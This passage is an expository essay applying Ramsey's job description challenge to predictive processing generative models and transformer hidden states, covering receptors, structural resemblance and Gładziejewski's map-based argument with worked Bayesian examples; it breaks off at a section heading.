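# Ramsey's job-description challenge: do predictive generative models and transformer hidden states really represent?

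## What counts as a representation, and the two kinds of predictor examined here

In cognitive science, an internal representation is a state inside a system that stands in for something else and helps the system deal with it. Psychologists use such states to explain how a rat finds its way through a maze or how a person recognises a face. Machine-learning researchers use the same word for patterns of numbers inside a neural network. Philosophers disagree about which of these states count as representations. Two systems that work by prediction have become test cases. One is the brain, which, according to the theory of predictive processing, predicts its own sensory input. The other is the transformer, the type of neural network that most current language models use to predict text.

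A street map and the metal strip in an old thermostat both help a system respond to its surroundings, but only the map seems to stand in for something. A walker heading for the station can study the map at home, try out a route on it, and get lost because one of its streets no longer exists. The strip is made of two metals that expand at different rates, so it bends as the room warms and eventually switches the heating off. Its curve could be described as a representation of the temperature, but Drossbucket's blog essay *The middle distance* (2019) captures the usual reaction, which is that the coupling is so direct that the extra vocabulary adds nothing to the physics. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) finds that philosophers nearly all agree that representations stand in for things but have no settled view of what standing in requires.

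### Vehicle, target and content

Philosophers distinguish between a representation's vehicle, target and content. The *vehicle* is the physical thing that does the representing. For a town map, it is the sheet of printed paper. The *target* is what the vehicle represents, here the town. The *content* is how the vehicle presents the target as being, for instance with the station north of the river. If the station is really south of the river, the content is inaccurate and the map misrepresents the town. Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, adds that a vehicle represents a target only for someone, or within some system.

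The possibility of error is important here. Suppose a state in an animal's brain usually occurs when a dog is near, and occasionally when a sheep is. We would like to count the sheep cases as mistakes. But if a state represents whatever triggers it, then its content is "dog or sheep" and it is never wrong. Dogs also trigger the state only through dog-shaped patterns on the retina, so perhaps the state represents those patterns, and then a sheep that casts the same pattern produces no mistake either. Facchin concludes that content must be definite, and must be about things in the world beyond the state's nearest cause. The problem of the nearest cause is an obvious worry for a system whose only contact with dogs is the word "dog".

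A representation must have content and also function as a representation, and something can have content without functioning as a representation. Facchin's example is a newspaper rolled up to swat flies. It still carries the same news, true or false, but the news makes no difference to its use as a swatter.

The philosopher William Ramsey built a test on this gap. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) uses a compass to separate the two demands. The position of the needle depends, by physical law, on magnetic north, and this accounts for its content by explaining how it comes to be about magnetic north. The compass functions as a representation because somebody reads the needle to find out which way they are facing. A person could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that anyone navigates with a compass.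 Similarly, pieces of driftwood that happen to lie in the pattern of a route to a nearby lake represent nothing until someone uses them as a map.

Nobody inside a brain reads its states the way a person reads a gauge, and positing an inner reader only raises the question of how that reader represents. So a theorist who posits inner representations has to explain, in physical or computational terms, how a state functions as a representation in the system. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge. The state's content has to be "in some way pertinent to how it is used". Calling a state a representation doesn't make it one, just as calling something a pump doesn't make it one if it only soaks up a chemical.

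Ramsey considers describing the job a representation does more urgent than explaining where its content comes from. A scientist can leave the source of content to philosophers, but has no reason to call a theory representational without being able to describe that job. If every inner state that responds to one thing and causes another counted as a representation, any mechanism for producing behaviour would have to contain representations, and the claim that minds work by representing could never turn out false. In *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, Ramsey (2016) later argued that some theories usually treated as rivals are complementary, because they address different demands.

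### How predictive processing works

The brain has to work out what caused the signals it receives from the senses, but one signal can have many causes. *Predictive coding and representationalism* (Gładziejewski, 2015) gives the example of a tiger and a tiger-like plush toy. According to predictive coding, the brain handles the ambiguity roughly as Bayesian statistics would, by weighing how well each hypothesis predicts the signal (its likelihood) together with how probable the hypothesis was beforehand (its prior). To use invented numbers, suppose stripes and teeth appear with probability 0.9 if a tiger is present and 0.6 if a toy is. The tiger hypothesis predicts the signal better, but in a shop where toy tigers are ten thousand times as common as live ones, the odds favour the toy by 10,000 × 0.6/0.9, or about 6,700 to 1.

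To compare hypotheses in this way the brain needs a *generative model*, a model of how hidden causes produce data, which can be run to predict the data. "Hidden" means only that the brain has no direct access to the causes. Facchin gives the basic form as

s = f(c) + ω

where s is the sensory signal, c the hidden causes, f the way the causes produce the signal, and ω noise. Real signals depend on causes at several scales, so the full model stacks such equations, with the causes at one level predicting those at the level below. A high-level cause such as "night-time" forces "direct sunlight" to a low value, and that in turn constrains the colours the model predicts.

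*Prediction error* is the mismatch between the predicted signal and the one that arrives. Suppose a toy model has a single cause, and the signal is always twice the cause. If the current estimate of the cause is 3, the model predicts a signal of 6. If the signal that arrives is 10, the error is 4. The system can remove this error in the short term in two ways. In perception, it raises the estimate to 5, so that the prediction becomes 10. In *active inference*, it acts on the world or moves its body until the signal drops to 6. Over a longer period, it can also learn by changing the factor of two.

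In predictive processing, a network of layers does this work. Each layer sends predictions to the one below, and errors travel back up and revise the estimates that produced the predictions. Facchin describes an early demonstration, a network that Rao and Ballard trained on natural images in 1999. Its lower units came to respond to edges and bars. Like neurons in the visual system, some of these units responded strongly to a short bar but stopped responding when the bar extended past their patch of the image. Rao and Ballard proposed that a long bar leaves little error because it is easy to predict from its surroundings. When they blocked the signals from the higher level to the lower one, the effect disappeared.

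The system also estimates how reliable a signal is (its *precision*) and gives less weight to errors from unreliable signals. Facchin uses this to explain a study in which Merckelbach and van der Ven played students white noise and told them it contained a faint recording of "White Christmas". A third of them reported hearing the song. On this explanation, they expected a poor recording, so a poor match between the noise and the song did not lead them to reject the hypothesis that it was playing.

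The same weighting helps explain movement. On this theory, the brain closes a hand by predicting the sensations of a closed hand. Evidence that the hand is still open would normally correct that prediction, but the brain temporarily gives that evidence less weight, and reflexes in the spinal cord contract the muscles until the prediction comes true. Neuroscientists still dispute whether brains work this way, but the question about representation doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns what the theory posits.

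### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The pieces are *tokens*, which are whole words or parts of words, and the quantity the model computes is

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

A model might give the highest probability to "be" after "To be or not to" (an example from Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

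A transformer first looks up a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each token in the text. At this stage, the list for "bank" is the same whether the text concerns rivers or money. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information to each position from other positions, weighted by relevance. In a model that generates text, this information comes only from earlier positions. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the numbers at "it". A further step then transforms the numbers at each position separately. The resulting list for one position at one layer is a *hidden state*. If "To be or not to" makes five tokens, a model with twelve layers produces sixty hidden states in computing its prediction.

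The model uses the last hidden state at the final position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A separate step picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. The attention proportions change with every input, but the rules for computing them are stored in the network's *weights*, the numbers on its connections, which are set by training. During training, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of existing text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers then usually train the model further on example conversations and on human rankings of its answers.

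Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the activity of a layer geometrically. A list of n numbers picks out a point in a space with n dimensions, the *activation space*, where points can lie nearer to one another or further apart. This matters because distances and directions are relations, and relations are what a map shares with a town. (The word "hidden" can mislead here. The hidden causes of predictive processing are mostly out in the world, whereas a transformer's hidden states are inside the network.)

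The fact that engineers call these states representations is weak evidence that they are. Millière and Buckner point out that the word in machine learning often covers any pattern of activity that correlates with some feature of the input or mediates between layers. The thermostat's strip also meets that standard.

### What happens to the error

Both systems predict, and both improve by reducing error. The main difference is that a predictive processing system keeps comparing the incoming signal with its predictions while it runs, and uses the mismatch to correct itself. A trained transformer normally runs with fixed weights and no such error signal. When it generates text, there is no correct next token to compare with its probabilities. If a user replies with something the model gave a very low probability, the reply enters as more input. It can change every later prediction, but the network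 does not compare it with what it predicted.

Facchin makes clear that recognition in predictive processing leaves the learned weights unchanged, so fixed weights don't distinguish the transformer from the brain. The difference is that, in predictive processing, the error corrects the current estimate of the causes from moment to moment, as when the 3 became a 5 in the toy model, and the transformer lacks this correction.

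*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which the provider updates a deployed model centrally every few weeks or months rather than after each conversation. But *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, covers methods that keep learning in use. One of them, TTT-E2E, updates parts of the model by next-token prediction on the text it is processing, so the model does have an error signal at run time.

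Some researchers think the contrast goes deeper than error signals. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2025) argue that generative AI learns passive models, whereas an organism's generative model has to capture and control the sensory consequences of the organism's actions, which anchors the model to a body and a world. Several of them helped develop active inference, which also emphasizes action. How much either difference bears on representation is a separate question. A printed map receives no error signal and does nothing, though its user does notice when a street is missing, and it is still one of the clearest cases of a representation.

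### The question, and the order of the judgement

For both generative models and transformer hidden states, Ramsey's challenge is to show that they do a job recognisable as representing, and are not just inner causes that people happen to describe in representational terms. How a system was trained does not settle this. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a system only predicts tokens because its makers trained it to predict tokens, and it is no safer to infer from impressive answers that a system has rich inner models of the world.

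This report starts with brains because philosophers have worked out the conditions for representation in detail there. Ramsey's use of the test comes first, followed by the central case, Gładziejewski's argument that generative models pass because they work as maps do. Facchin rejects this argument, questioning whether any physical structure in a predictive system resembles the world in the required way, and whether the conditions, even if a system met them all, would distinguish a map from a thermostat.

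Evidence that transformers represent has to come in a particular order. Finding a pattern in activation space that matches, say, the layout of cities is only a start because, as Williams stresses, almost anything corresponds to almost anything else under some mapping. The next step is to test whether the network's own processing uses the pattern, and then whether the pattern is about cities or only about the way people write about them. The last step is to test whether the network can use the pattern as a walker can use a map when the town is out of sight, and whether it can find out that the pattern is wrong.

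## How Ramsey's test is applied, and which posits fail it

Ramsey devised the job description challenge as part of a larger argument about where cognitive science was heading. The older, "classical" approach treats thinking as computation over symbols, much as a program processes stored data. Connectionist models replaced the symbols with networks of simple units that pass activity to one another, but connectionists still called the networks' inner states representations. *Demands on a representational theory* compares these states to the celestial spheres. Ptolemy's astronomy needed a solid sphere to hold the stars in formation while they circled the Earth. In Copernicus's astronomy the Earth spins instead, so the sphere had no function, but he and others kept it. Ramsey thinks many newer theories of the mind have kept representations in much the same way.

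Ramsey's aim was to defend the idea that minds represent against a "creeping deflationism" on which virtually every system represents, but people have read his challenge as an attack on representation as such. The Brains Blog's *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a review of the book, listed the truth of connectionism among his premises and gave his conclusion as eliminative materialism, here the view that the beliefs and desires of everyday psychology don't exist. Ramsey replied in the comments that his claim is conditional. Eliminativism follows if connectionist models of a certain kind are right, but whether they are right is an empirical question.

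### What loose use of the word costs

Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, argues that scientists stretch the word "representation" so far because they habitually define cognition as the processing of representations. Under that definition, a researcher whose model contains no representations seems not to have a theory of cognition at all. Researchers therefore have an incentive to find some, and they accept almost any state that the input activates and that affects the output. The claim that minds represent then becomes trivial.

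The psychologist Roitblat, whom Ramsey quotes in his 2007 book, defined a representation as any internal change that experience causes, and concluded that the existence of representations is hardly worth disputing. By that definition, a muscle enlarged by exercise is a representation. But psychologists posit representations partly to explain mistakes. For example, a rat turns left because its map of the maze is wrong. A muscle can't be wrong about anything. So someone who adopts Roitblat's definition and still explains errors by false representations is relying on a richer notion than the one they defined.

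### Comparing a posit with a clear case

Ramsey doubts that any short definition of representation, however strict, will work. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and then behaves in a way that depends on Y. By this definition, a beer that Ramsey drinks designates his earlier meal, because his digestion takes in the beer and then behaves in a way that depends on what he has already eaten. Ramsey suspects that "representation" is like "game", a word for a cluster of cases that share various features but have no common essence.

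Ramsey therefore compares posits with familiar representations, a method Gładziejewski calls the compare-to-prototype strategy. He starts with something everyone already counts as a representation, such as a map or a fuel gauge, and works out what it does for its user. A fuel gauge, for instance, shows a driver how much petrol is left, and the driver can use this to decide whether to stop. Ramsey then looks at what the posit does according to the theory that posits it, whatever the theory calls it, and asks whether the two jobs are similar enough.

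The comparison can count against a posit as well as for it. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, imagines an inner structure that turns out to work like a battery. Saying that it represents how much longer some process can run would add nothing to the description of it as a battery, and might lead researchers to ask how the structure encodes a message when they should ask how it stores energy.

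Ramsey admits that deciding how similar is similar enough is a judgement call, and Gładziejewski and Facchin both ask for a "nontrivial" match. The useful question is whether the theory gives the state a role that we can recognise as representing. Ramsey rules out two easier questions. One is whether the state can be described in representational terms, since anything can be, and even a rock can be described as believing that it should sit still. The other is whether such a description is strictly necessary, since physics could in principle describe any system without mentioning representation.

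Gładziejewski and Facchin also agree that similarity to a prototype is sufficient for passing the test but not necessary. A posit that is nothing like a map may resemble some other clear case of representation, or it may count as a representation because of its explanatory role in a theory. Ramsey accepts at least one kind of posit for the second reason.

### Structural, input-output and tacit representations

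Ramsey sorts posits by what is supposed to make them representations, and so arrives at four kinds. Two of them pass.

*Structural representations* pass because they work as maps and models do. A theory might explain how a rat gets home by positing an inner map of its surroundings. The rat's brain works out a route on the map, and the route succeeds because the map's layout matches the land's. In Sprevak's (2011) reconstruction of the argument, in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, the rat's success would be a mystery if the parts of the map did not stand for parts of its surroundings. The match need not be visible. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, recalls Kenneth Craik's example of Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but works in the same way as the tide in the relevant respects.

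*Input-output representations* pass Ramsey's test because of how classical theories break a task into parts. Suppose a machine multiplies 4 by 3 by adding 4 to itself repeatedly. One part of the machine receives two signals and sends out a third. To explain how this contributes to multiplication, we have to treat the signals as standing for 4, 4 and 8. If they stand for nothing, the part isn't adding, and we can no longer explain how the machine multiplies. This reasoning doesn't compare the signals with a map or gauge, and Gładziejewski cites it as evidence that comparison with a prototype is not Ramsey's only method.

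Morgan doubts Ramsey's inference because breaking a clever ability into simpler ones is meant to produce parts that don't have to deal with what the whole deals with. The parts of a system that recognises faces, for example, might handle only differences in brightness. Adding makes the inference look safer than it is, because there the parts and the whole both deal with numbers. Still, a part that compares brightness may need signals that stand for brightness, so Morgan's objection is strongest against the assumption that inner representations must be about the same things as the overall task.

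*Tacit representations* fail the test. Suppose a connectionist network has learned to turn printed English words into sounds. It pronounces "hat" and "hate" differently, but no unit or connection contains the rule about the final "e". Connectionists sometimes say that the network represents the rule tacitly, through all its connection strengths. Ramsey answers, in Morgan's summary, that the connections merely dispose the network to settle into certain patterns of activity. All sorts of physical states do something similar. For example, a coiled spring is disposed to push back, but we don't say that it represents the law of elasticity.

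Morgan replies that being spread out doesn't disqualify a state from representing. An ordinary computer may scatter a stored symbol across its memory, and the symbol has a definite identity only because of how the processor reads it. This seems right, but it shows only that a distributed state *could* represent. To show that such a state passes the test, the network's defenders would still have to describe something the connections do beyond producing the right output.

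Some critics think connectionist networks may contain structural representations, a kind of representation Ramsey accepts. Morgan reports work by Garzón and Rodriguez, who point out that when a trained network sorts things into categories, the distances between its patterns of activity reflect relations among those things. Ramsey grants that a few newer theories posit inner models but treats them as exceptions, whereas Morgan finds such models throughout contemporary neuroscience. This dispute is about which theories contain which posits, so Ramsey could be wrong about it and still be right about the four kinds.

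### The case against receptors

Some cells in a frog's visual system respond to a bug at a particular place in view and cause the frog to snap its tongue in that direction. Researchers call these cells bug detectors. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, calls states of this sort "receptors". As Gładziejewski summarises his conclusion, the frog's cell is a causal link between the bug and the tongue, though it seems natural to say that its firing represents a bug. The closest familiar representations are fuel gauges and compass needles, which also vary reliably with some condition. But a person reads a gauge and may then do any number of things with the information, while nobody reads the frog's cell in this way.

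Defenders of receptors usually turn to the philosopher Fred Dretske. In Dretske's early version, which Facchin sets out in terms of probability, a state V *indicates* a condition T if and only if

P(T | V) = 1

so that whenever V occurs, T is certain. To use invented numbers, suppose that 95% of the cell's firings occur when there is a bug and the other 5% when there is a drifting speck of dirt. Then P(bug | V) is 0.95, and the cell does not indicate bugs. But P(bug or speck | V) is 1, so the cell indicates "bug or speck", which is the problem of the dog and the sheep again.

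Dretske's later version lowers the bar. V indicates T if T is one of the conditions that between them account for every occurrence of V, and

P(T | V) > P(T).

If a bug is in view 1% of the time, the cell's firing raises the probability of a bug from 0.01 to 0.95, which is enough for the firing to indicate a bug. The firing probably makes a speck more likely too, so Dretske adds a condition about function: V must be *supposed to* indicate T. This holds if natural selection, learning or a designer recruited V because V indicates T. If frogs have the cell because its firing indicated bugs to their ancestors, then a firing caused by a speck is an error.

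Facchin accepts that this gives receptors content. But it applies equally well to the firing pin of a gun, an example that Sprevak credits to Ramsey. If the pin is touching the cartridge, it is much more likely that someone has pulled the trigger. Gunmakers include the pin because its position depends on the trigger in this way. So the pin indicates that someone has pulled the trigger, and has the function of indicating this. But surely a gun doesn't represent anything. The pin transmits a push, and once we know how, calling it a representation explains nothing more. Since Dretske's conditions give the frog's cell the same job as the pin, meeting them can't be what makes the cell a representation.

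A defender could accept that firing pins represent. Facchin points out that thermostat strips, the light-sensitive cells in smoke detectors and anything else that reliably coordinates with its surroundings would then represent too, and calls this *panrepresentationalism*. It differs from the harmless fact that anything can represent for an interpreter, as when a detective reads a cigarette butt as a sign that the murderer smokes. Receptors are supposed to represent without an interpreter. If firing pins do that as well, the notion of representation is no longer distinctively psychological, and saying that the mind represents tells us very little about minds.

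In the discussion on The Brains Blog, Eric Thomson argued, following Dretske, that the information a state carries explains why it is connected to one behaviour and not another, because learning would have wired it differently if it had carried different information. Another commenter gave what they took to be Ramsey's response, that the causal relations which allow a state to carry information can explain the connection without the information. The firing pin supports this response, because a gunmaker would also have put the pin elsewhere if its position had depended on something else.

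Sprevak has a better objection, which is that a receptor might also be a stand-in. Neuroscientists treat cells that respond to edges as parts of a larger model of the scene, and they explain an animal's success partly by what it infers from that model. Ramsey's argument doesn't rule out this further use, so it counts against states whose only known job is to respond and trigger, but not against every state we can describe as a receptor. Morgan and Facchin argue that some receptors do everything that structural representations do. That would weaken the case that maps represent as much as it would strengthen the case that receptors do.

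Another way to save receptors is to count them as representations only in certain systems. *Representation Re-construed* proposes that scientists ascribe representations of this kind only to systems they regard as organisms. That excludes guns and thermostats, which scientists indeed don't describe as representing. But the same relay would then represent in a frog and not in a machine, even though it does the same job in both, so the proposal doesn't explain what the relay does that amounts to representing.

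### Does the method trust intuition too much?

Scientists often give ordinary words technical meanings. Physicists, for example, define "work" without reference to how tiring a task is, and nobody thinks they are confused. Similarly, a neuroscientist's use of "representation" may not have to match our ordinary understanding of representations such as maps.

Ramsey answers with an imaginary theory on which representations cause most diseases. What it calls "representations" are viruses and bacteria, doing what they ordinarily do. The theorist protests that "representation" is a technical term and that these posits explain a great deal. They do, but as infectious agents, and the theory contains no representations. Ramsey also points out that redefinition would make hard questions too easy to settle. For example, we could prove that machines are conscious by defining consciousness as electrical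 activity.

This criticism doesn't apply to the physicist, because nobody draws conclusions about tiredness from the technical sense of "work". But people do draw conclusions from calling something a "representation", especially about error and about what a system knows. If a scientist gave up those conclusions, Ramsey would have little to object to except a misleading label.

Ramsey requires only enough overlap with the everyday notion of representation for the role to be recognisable, not a perfect match. Gładziejewski adds that an inner representation can have properties that no map has, and can share a map's properties in a somewhat different form. In his 2015 paper, Ramsey also warns against letting common sense restrict theories of the mind. This is compatible with his reliance on the everyday notion, because he uses that notion to decide whether a given state would count as a representation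 and leaves it to science to discover whether the mind contains any.

A more serious problem is that informed people disagree about the cases. The Brains Blog's reviewer thought something like Dretske's account was probably the best foundation for a theory of representation. Thomson thought it obvious that a returning honeybee represents where the nectar is. The firing pin example counts against such views, but it also relies on intuition, and someone sure enough about the bee could take it to show only that Dretske's conditions need an addition. The method is therefore most reliable when a posit's role is very close to that of a map or a firing pin, and much less reliable for roles in between.

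Some philosophers would avoid applying the test by treating talk of representations as a convenient way of speaking that doesn't commit them to states that really do a representing job. Ramsey (2021) examines three such proposals in *Defending Representation Realism* and argues that each either misdescribes scientific practice or amounts to one of the positions it was meant to avoid, that there really are representations or that there are none.

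### Does the method need an inner reader?

Maps and gauges have users with minds. If we judge inner states by comparing them with maps and gauges, we may bring back the inner reader, who would need representations too.

Ramsey's solution relies on the American philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of sign. Some signs represent by resembling their objects, as maps do, some by a causal or lawlike connection, as a tree's rings represent its age, and some by convention, as words do. Ramsey argues that only signs that work by resemblance can function as representations inside a system without a mind to interpret them.

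If engineers connected Kelvin's tide predictor to a harbour gate, so that the gate opened whenever the machine indicated high tide, the gate would open at the right times without anyone reading the machine, because the machine goes through the same cycle as the sea. Similarly, Morgan argues that a computation can manipulate inner models by purely formal steps, and that the results guide behaviour because the models share the structure of what they model. By contrast, a fuel gauge with no driver to read it merely varies with the petrol. If we connected it to a valve, it would be very like the thermostat.

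Theories that rely on an internal interpreter without explaining it fail the challenge in another way. On one reading of Ruth Millikan's account, a state is a representation if another part of the system "consumes" it as a sign of some condition. Ramsey objects that this doesn't explain what consuming a sign amounts to inside a brain. Millikan also counts the flow of adrenaline in a threatening situation as close to representational. Ramsey thinks Millikan explains too little of what representing involves, while Dretske explains it fully but in terms that apply equally to a firing pin.

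### Separating the job from the content

Even if resemblance lets an inner model do its job, it may not determine what the model represents. Sprevak points out that the pattern of letters on a car's registration plate can match the pattern in a dog's name, though neither represents the other. And if a map resembles a town, the town also resembles the map, but the town doesn't represent the map. Sprevak thinks Ramsey mistakenly added a theory of content that the argument didn't need. One can hold that a rat uses an inner map without holding that resemblance makes it a map of the maze.

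In his book, Ramsey tries to say what fixes a representation's content. Morgan reads him as suggesting that a rat's inner map represents the rat's surroundings, rather than an arrangement of stars with the same structure, because the theory that posits the map is about how the rat gets around. Morgan objects that the map would then have had no definite content until scientists began to study rats. Morgan also finds the beginnings of a better answer in the book, that the map is about the surroundings that causally shape it.

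In the 2016 paper, Ramsey applies the distinction between function and content to the cognitive maps that scientists attribute to the animal hippocampus. Such a map could be a representation because the animal uses it to find routes, while its causal history determines which place it represents. Dretske's account might then succeed as a theory of content even though it fails as a theory of what representations do.

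Ward also distinguishes function from content, and discusses directive states, which specify what to do, as a command does. Ward argues that such a state is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours of the system. A state that can only make an animal freeze would not meet this condition, even if freezing were useful.

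## Gładziejewski's case that generative models do the work of maps

Ramsey accepted that an inner map would be a representation and left scientists to discover whether brains contain any. Gładziejewski argues, in the paper that *Synthese* printed in 2016, that predictive processing is committed to something very like them. Writers on the theory already called certain neurons "representation units", but he noticed that they rarely explained the phrase, which might have been only a device for introducing the theory to newcomers. His argument compares the theory's central posit, the generative model, with a map. It has four steps:

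1. A posit passes the job description challenge if what it does in its system is similar enough to what some familiar representation does for its user.
2. A map functions as a representation because it (a) resembles its terrain structurally, (b) guides its user's actions, (c) can do so while detached from the terrain, and (d) lets its user detect errors in it.
3. The generative models of predictive processing have all four properties.
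4. So generative models pass.

The first step is Ramsey's method of comparison. The second describes the prototype and assumes that having all four properties is enough to make something a representation. Most of the paper defends the third.

### What a map does for its user

A map guides action by standing in for the terrain. Someone in an unfamiliar city can use a map to decide where to turn instead of trying streets at random. How much detail a map needs depends on its use. An architect planning a housing estate needs far more detail than a tourist, who would find the extra lines distracting.

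Detachment can be partial or complete. A driver with satellite navigation is in constant contact with the city and corrects course by looking through the windscreen, but uses the map to prepare for each turning before the junction comes into view. Gładziejewski calls this partial detachment. Detachment is complete when someone in a European flat studies a map of Tokyo and learns how far apart its districts are.

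Users can also find out that a map is wrong. They usually can't compare it with the city directly, but they notice when they fail to arrive. The map may be out of date, or it may be accurate while the user believes they are in Upper Manhattan when they are in Brooklyn. Getting lost doesn't by itself show which of these happened.

### When one structure resembles another

For property (a), Gładziejewski uses a definition by the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. Take one system consisting of a set of objects V and a set ℜᵥ of relations among them, and another consisting of objects O and relations ℜₒ:

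Sᵥ = (V, ℜᵥ) and Sₒ = (O, ℜₒ)

Sᵥ resembles Sₒ if, for at least some objects in V and some relations in ℜᵥ, there is a one-to-one mapping φ from V to O and a one-to-one mapping ψ from ℜᵥ to ℜₒ such that

if R(v₁, v₂), then ψ(R)(φ(v₁), φ(v₂)).

In words, whenever a relation holds between two parts of the first system, its partner relation holds between the partners of those parts. On a town map, φ pairs each symbol with a building, and ψ pairs "is higher on the sheet than" with "is north of". If the symbol for the station is higher than the symbol for the church, the station has to be north of the church. The paired relations can be of different kinds, so a map can show height above sea level by colour.

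This resemblance is weaker than isomorphism, which requires every object and relation on each side to have a partner on the other. Gładziejewski sees this as an advantage, because good maps are selective and idealised, and a creature's model of the world presumably is too. But it also makes resemblance very easy to find, so he counts only resemblances that the user exploits, meaning that the user's success depends on them non-accidentally.

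The idea comes partly from Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, who argues that a resemblance can help determine what a set of states represents only if the system uses it. Facchin, in *Are generative models structural representations?*, puts Shea's two requirements into O'Brien and Opie's notation. A system can exploit a resemblance only if

- its later processing is systematically sensitive to the relations ℜᵥ, and
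- the objects O and the relations ℜₒ matter to what the system does.

A walker's use of a map meets both requirements, because distances on the map affect which route they choose and distances on the ground affect when they arrive. Facchin adapts an example from Shea of a resemblance that fails the first requirement. Suppose vervet monkeys have a different alarm call for each of three predators, with higher-pitched calls for taller predators. The pitches then mirror the heights, but if the monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare pitches, the resemblance plays no part in how they respond.

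Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, turn this dependence of success on resemblance into a causal claim that experimenters could test. On the account of causation they adopt, resemblance causes success if, in some circumstances, intervening on the degree of resemblance alone would change the degree of success. Their example is the rat's hippocampus, where each place cell responds to a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity resembles the layout of a maze. They imagine an experimenter distorting this pattern after a rat has learned the maze. If the rat exploits the resemblance, it should become worse at finding food, in proportion to the distortion.

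They expect the relationship to hold only up to a point. A model that copied the world in every detail would take too many resources to run, and it would fit chance details of past experience so closely that it predicted new cases badly.

### How a generative model could resemble the world

Gładziejewski describes an imaginary creature whose generative model has just two levels. The lower level registers sensory signals, and the upper level contains hidden variables, the model's counterparts of causes in the world. The creature builds this model from the statistical pattern in its signals. Gładziejewski treats the model as a Bayesian network, a structure of variables joined by links that specify how the probability of one depends on another. The model is supposed to match the world in three respects.

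The first is likelihoods. Tigers tend to cause roaring sounds and the sight of teeth and stripes, and the model contains a variable whose links to the sensory level make the same signals probable.

The second is dynamics. A tiger and a person tend to behave differently when they meet, and the model's variables for them should influence each other over time in a corresponding way. This lets the model predict how a scene will unfold, not just what it contains. Gładziejewski cites a model by Friston and Kiebel that recreates birdsong by simulating the processes that produce it.

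The third kind of match concerns priors. If live tigers are more common than toy ones where the creature lives, the model should assign the tiger hypothesis a higher probability before any evidence comes in. In the terms of O'Brien and Opie's definition, V contains the tiger and toy variables, O contains tigers and toys, and ψ pairs "has a higher prior than" with "is more common than". A model that gives toys the higher prior where live tigers are more common breaks the match. We could restore it by pairing the tiger variable with toys, but then the likelihoods would be wrong, because toys don't roar. Requiring all three kinds of match at once rules out many of the mappings that would make resemblance trivial.

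One of the paper's anonymous reviewers suggested a more direct argument for the same conclusion, which Gładziejewski reports in a footnote as a way to strengthen his case. On this argument, a creature that minimises prediction error must end up with a model whose structure matches the world's, because minimising error amounts to maximising *model evidence*, the probability of the signals given the model. This conclusion is too strong. Two models can posit different causes but give every possible sequence of signals the same probability, and so have the same evidence. Low error therefore guarantees a match with the pattern of the signals, but a match with their causes only so far as different causes produce different signals, including those the creature brings about by moving around and touching things.

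### The tiger and the toy

In Gładziejewski's running example, a creature faces a tiger but takes it for a plush toy. He gives no numbers, so those that follow are invented. Suppose that 90% of the tiger-like things in the creature's surroundings are tigers and 10% are toys, and that its model has matching priors of 0.9 and 0.1. It sees a still, striped shape. A tiger looks like that with probability 0.2, and a toy with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule,

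P(tiger | still, striped) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

A second creature lives in the same place and has the same likelihoods, but its priors are the wrong way round. Its posterior is 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03, so it approaches, whereas the first creature backs away.

Suppose that in the next moment a tiger moves with probability 0.7 and a toy with probability 0.01. The first model gives movement a probability of 0.692 × 0.7 + 0.308 × 0.01, which is about 0.49. The second gives it 0.027 × 0.7 + 0.973 × 0.01, or about 0.029. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so movement carries about 1.0 bit of surprise under the first model and 5.1 bits under the second.

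If the shape stays still, however, the second model does better, with 0.04 bits of surprise against the first model's 0.97. Gładziejewski allows that an inaccurate hypothesis can sometimes keep prediction error low, but his claim is about the average over many encounters. In this world, 49% of still, striped shapes go on to move, so the second model's average is 0.49 × 5.1 + 0.51 × 0.04, or about 2.5 bits, compared with 1.0 for the first model.

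The same sums for a world in which 90% of the tiger-like things are toys give the second column of this table.

| Average surprise, in bits (invented numbers) | World of mostly tigers | World of mostly toys |
|---|---|---|
| Model with priors 0.9 tiger, 0.1 toy | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Model with priors 0.1 tiger, 0.9 toy | 2.52 | 0.19 |

Toys are easier to predict than tigers, so the models can be compared only within each column. In each world, the model whose priors match that world predicts better.

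The table also helps with an objection that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski consider. An experimenter can change a resemblance only by changing the vehicle or the target, so the vehicle's structure might explain success without any appeal to resemblance. They answer that the vehicle's structure determines what the creature does, but not whether it succeeds. Changing the priors from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 makes a creature more willing to hug striped things in either world, which is a mistake in the first world and an improvement in the second. To predict whether the change will help, we need to know how the model compares with the world.

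The sums show that *if* a creature relies on a model of this kind, its success depends on how well the model fits. They don't show that a creature needs a model to succeed, since one with a fixed habit of running away from stripes would survive the tigers too.

### From prediction to action

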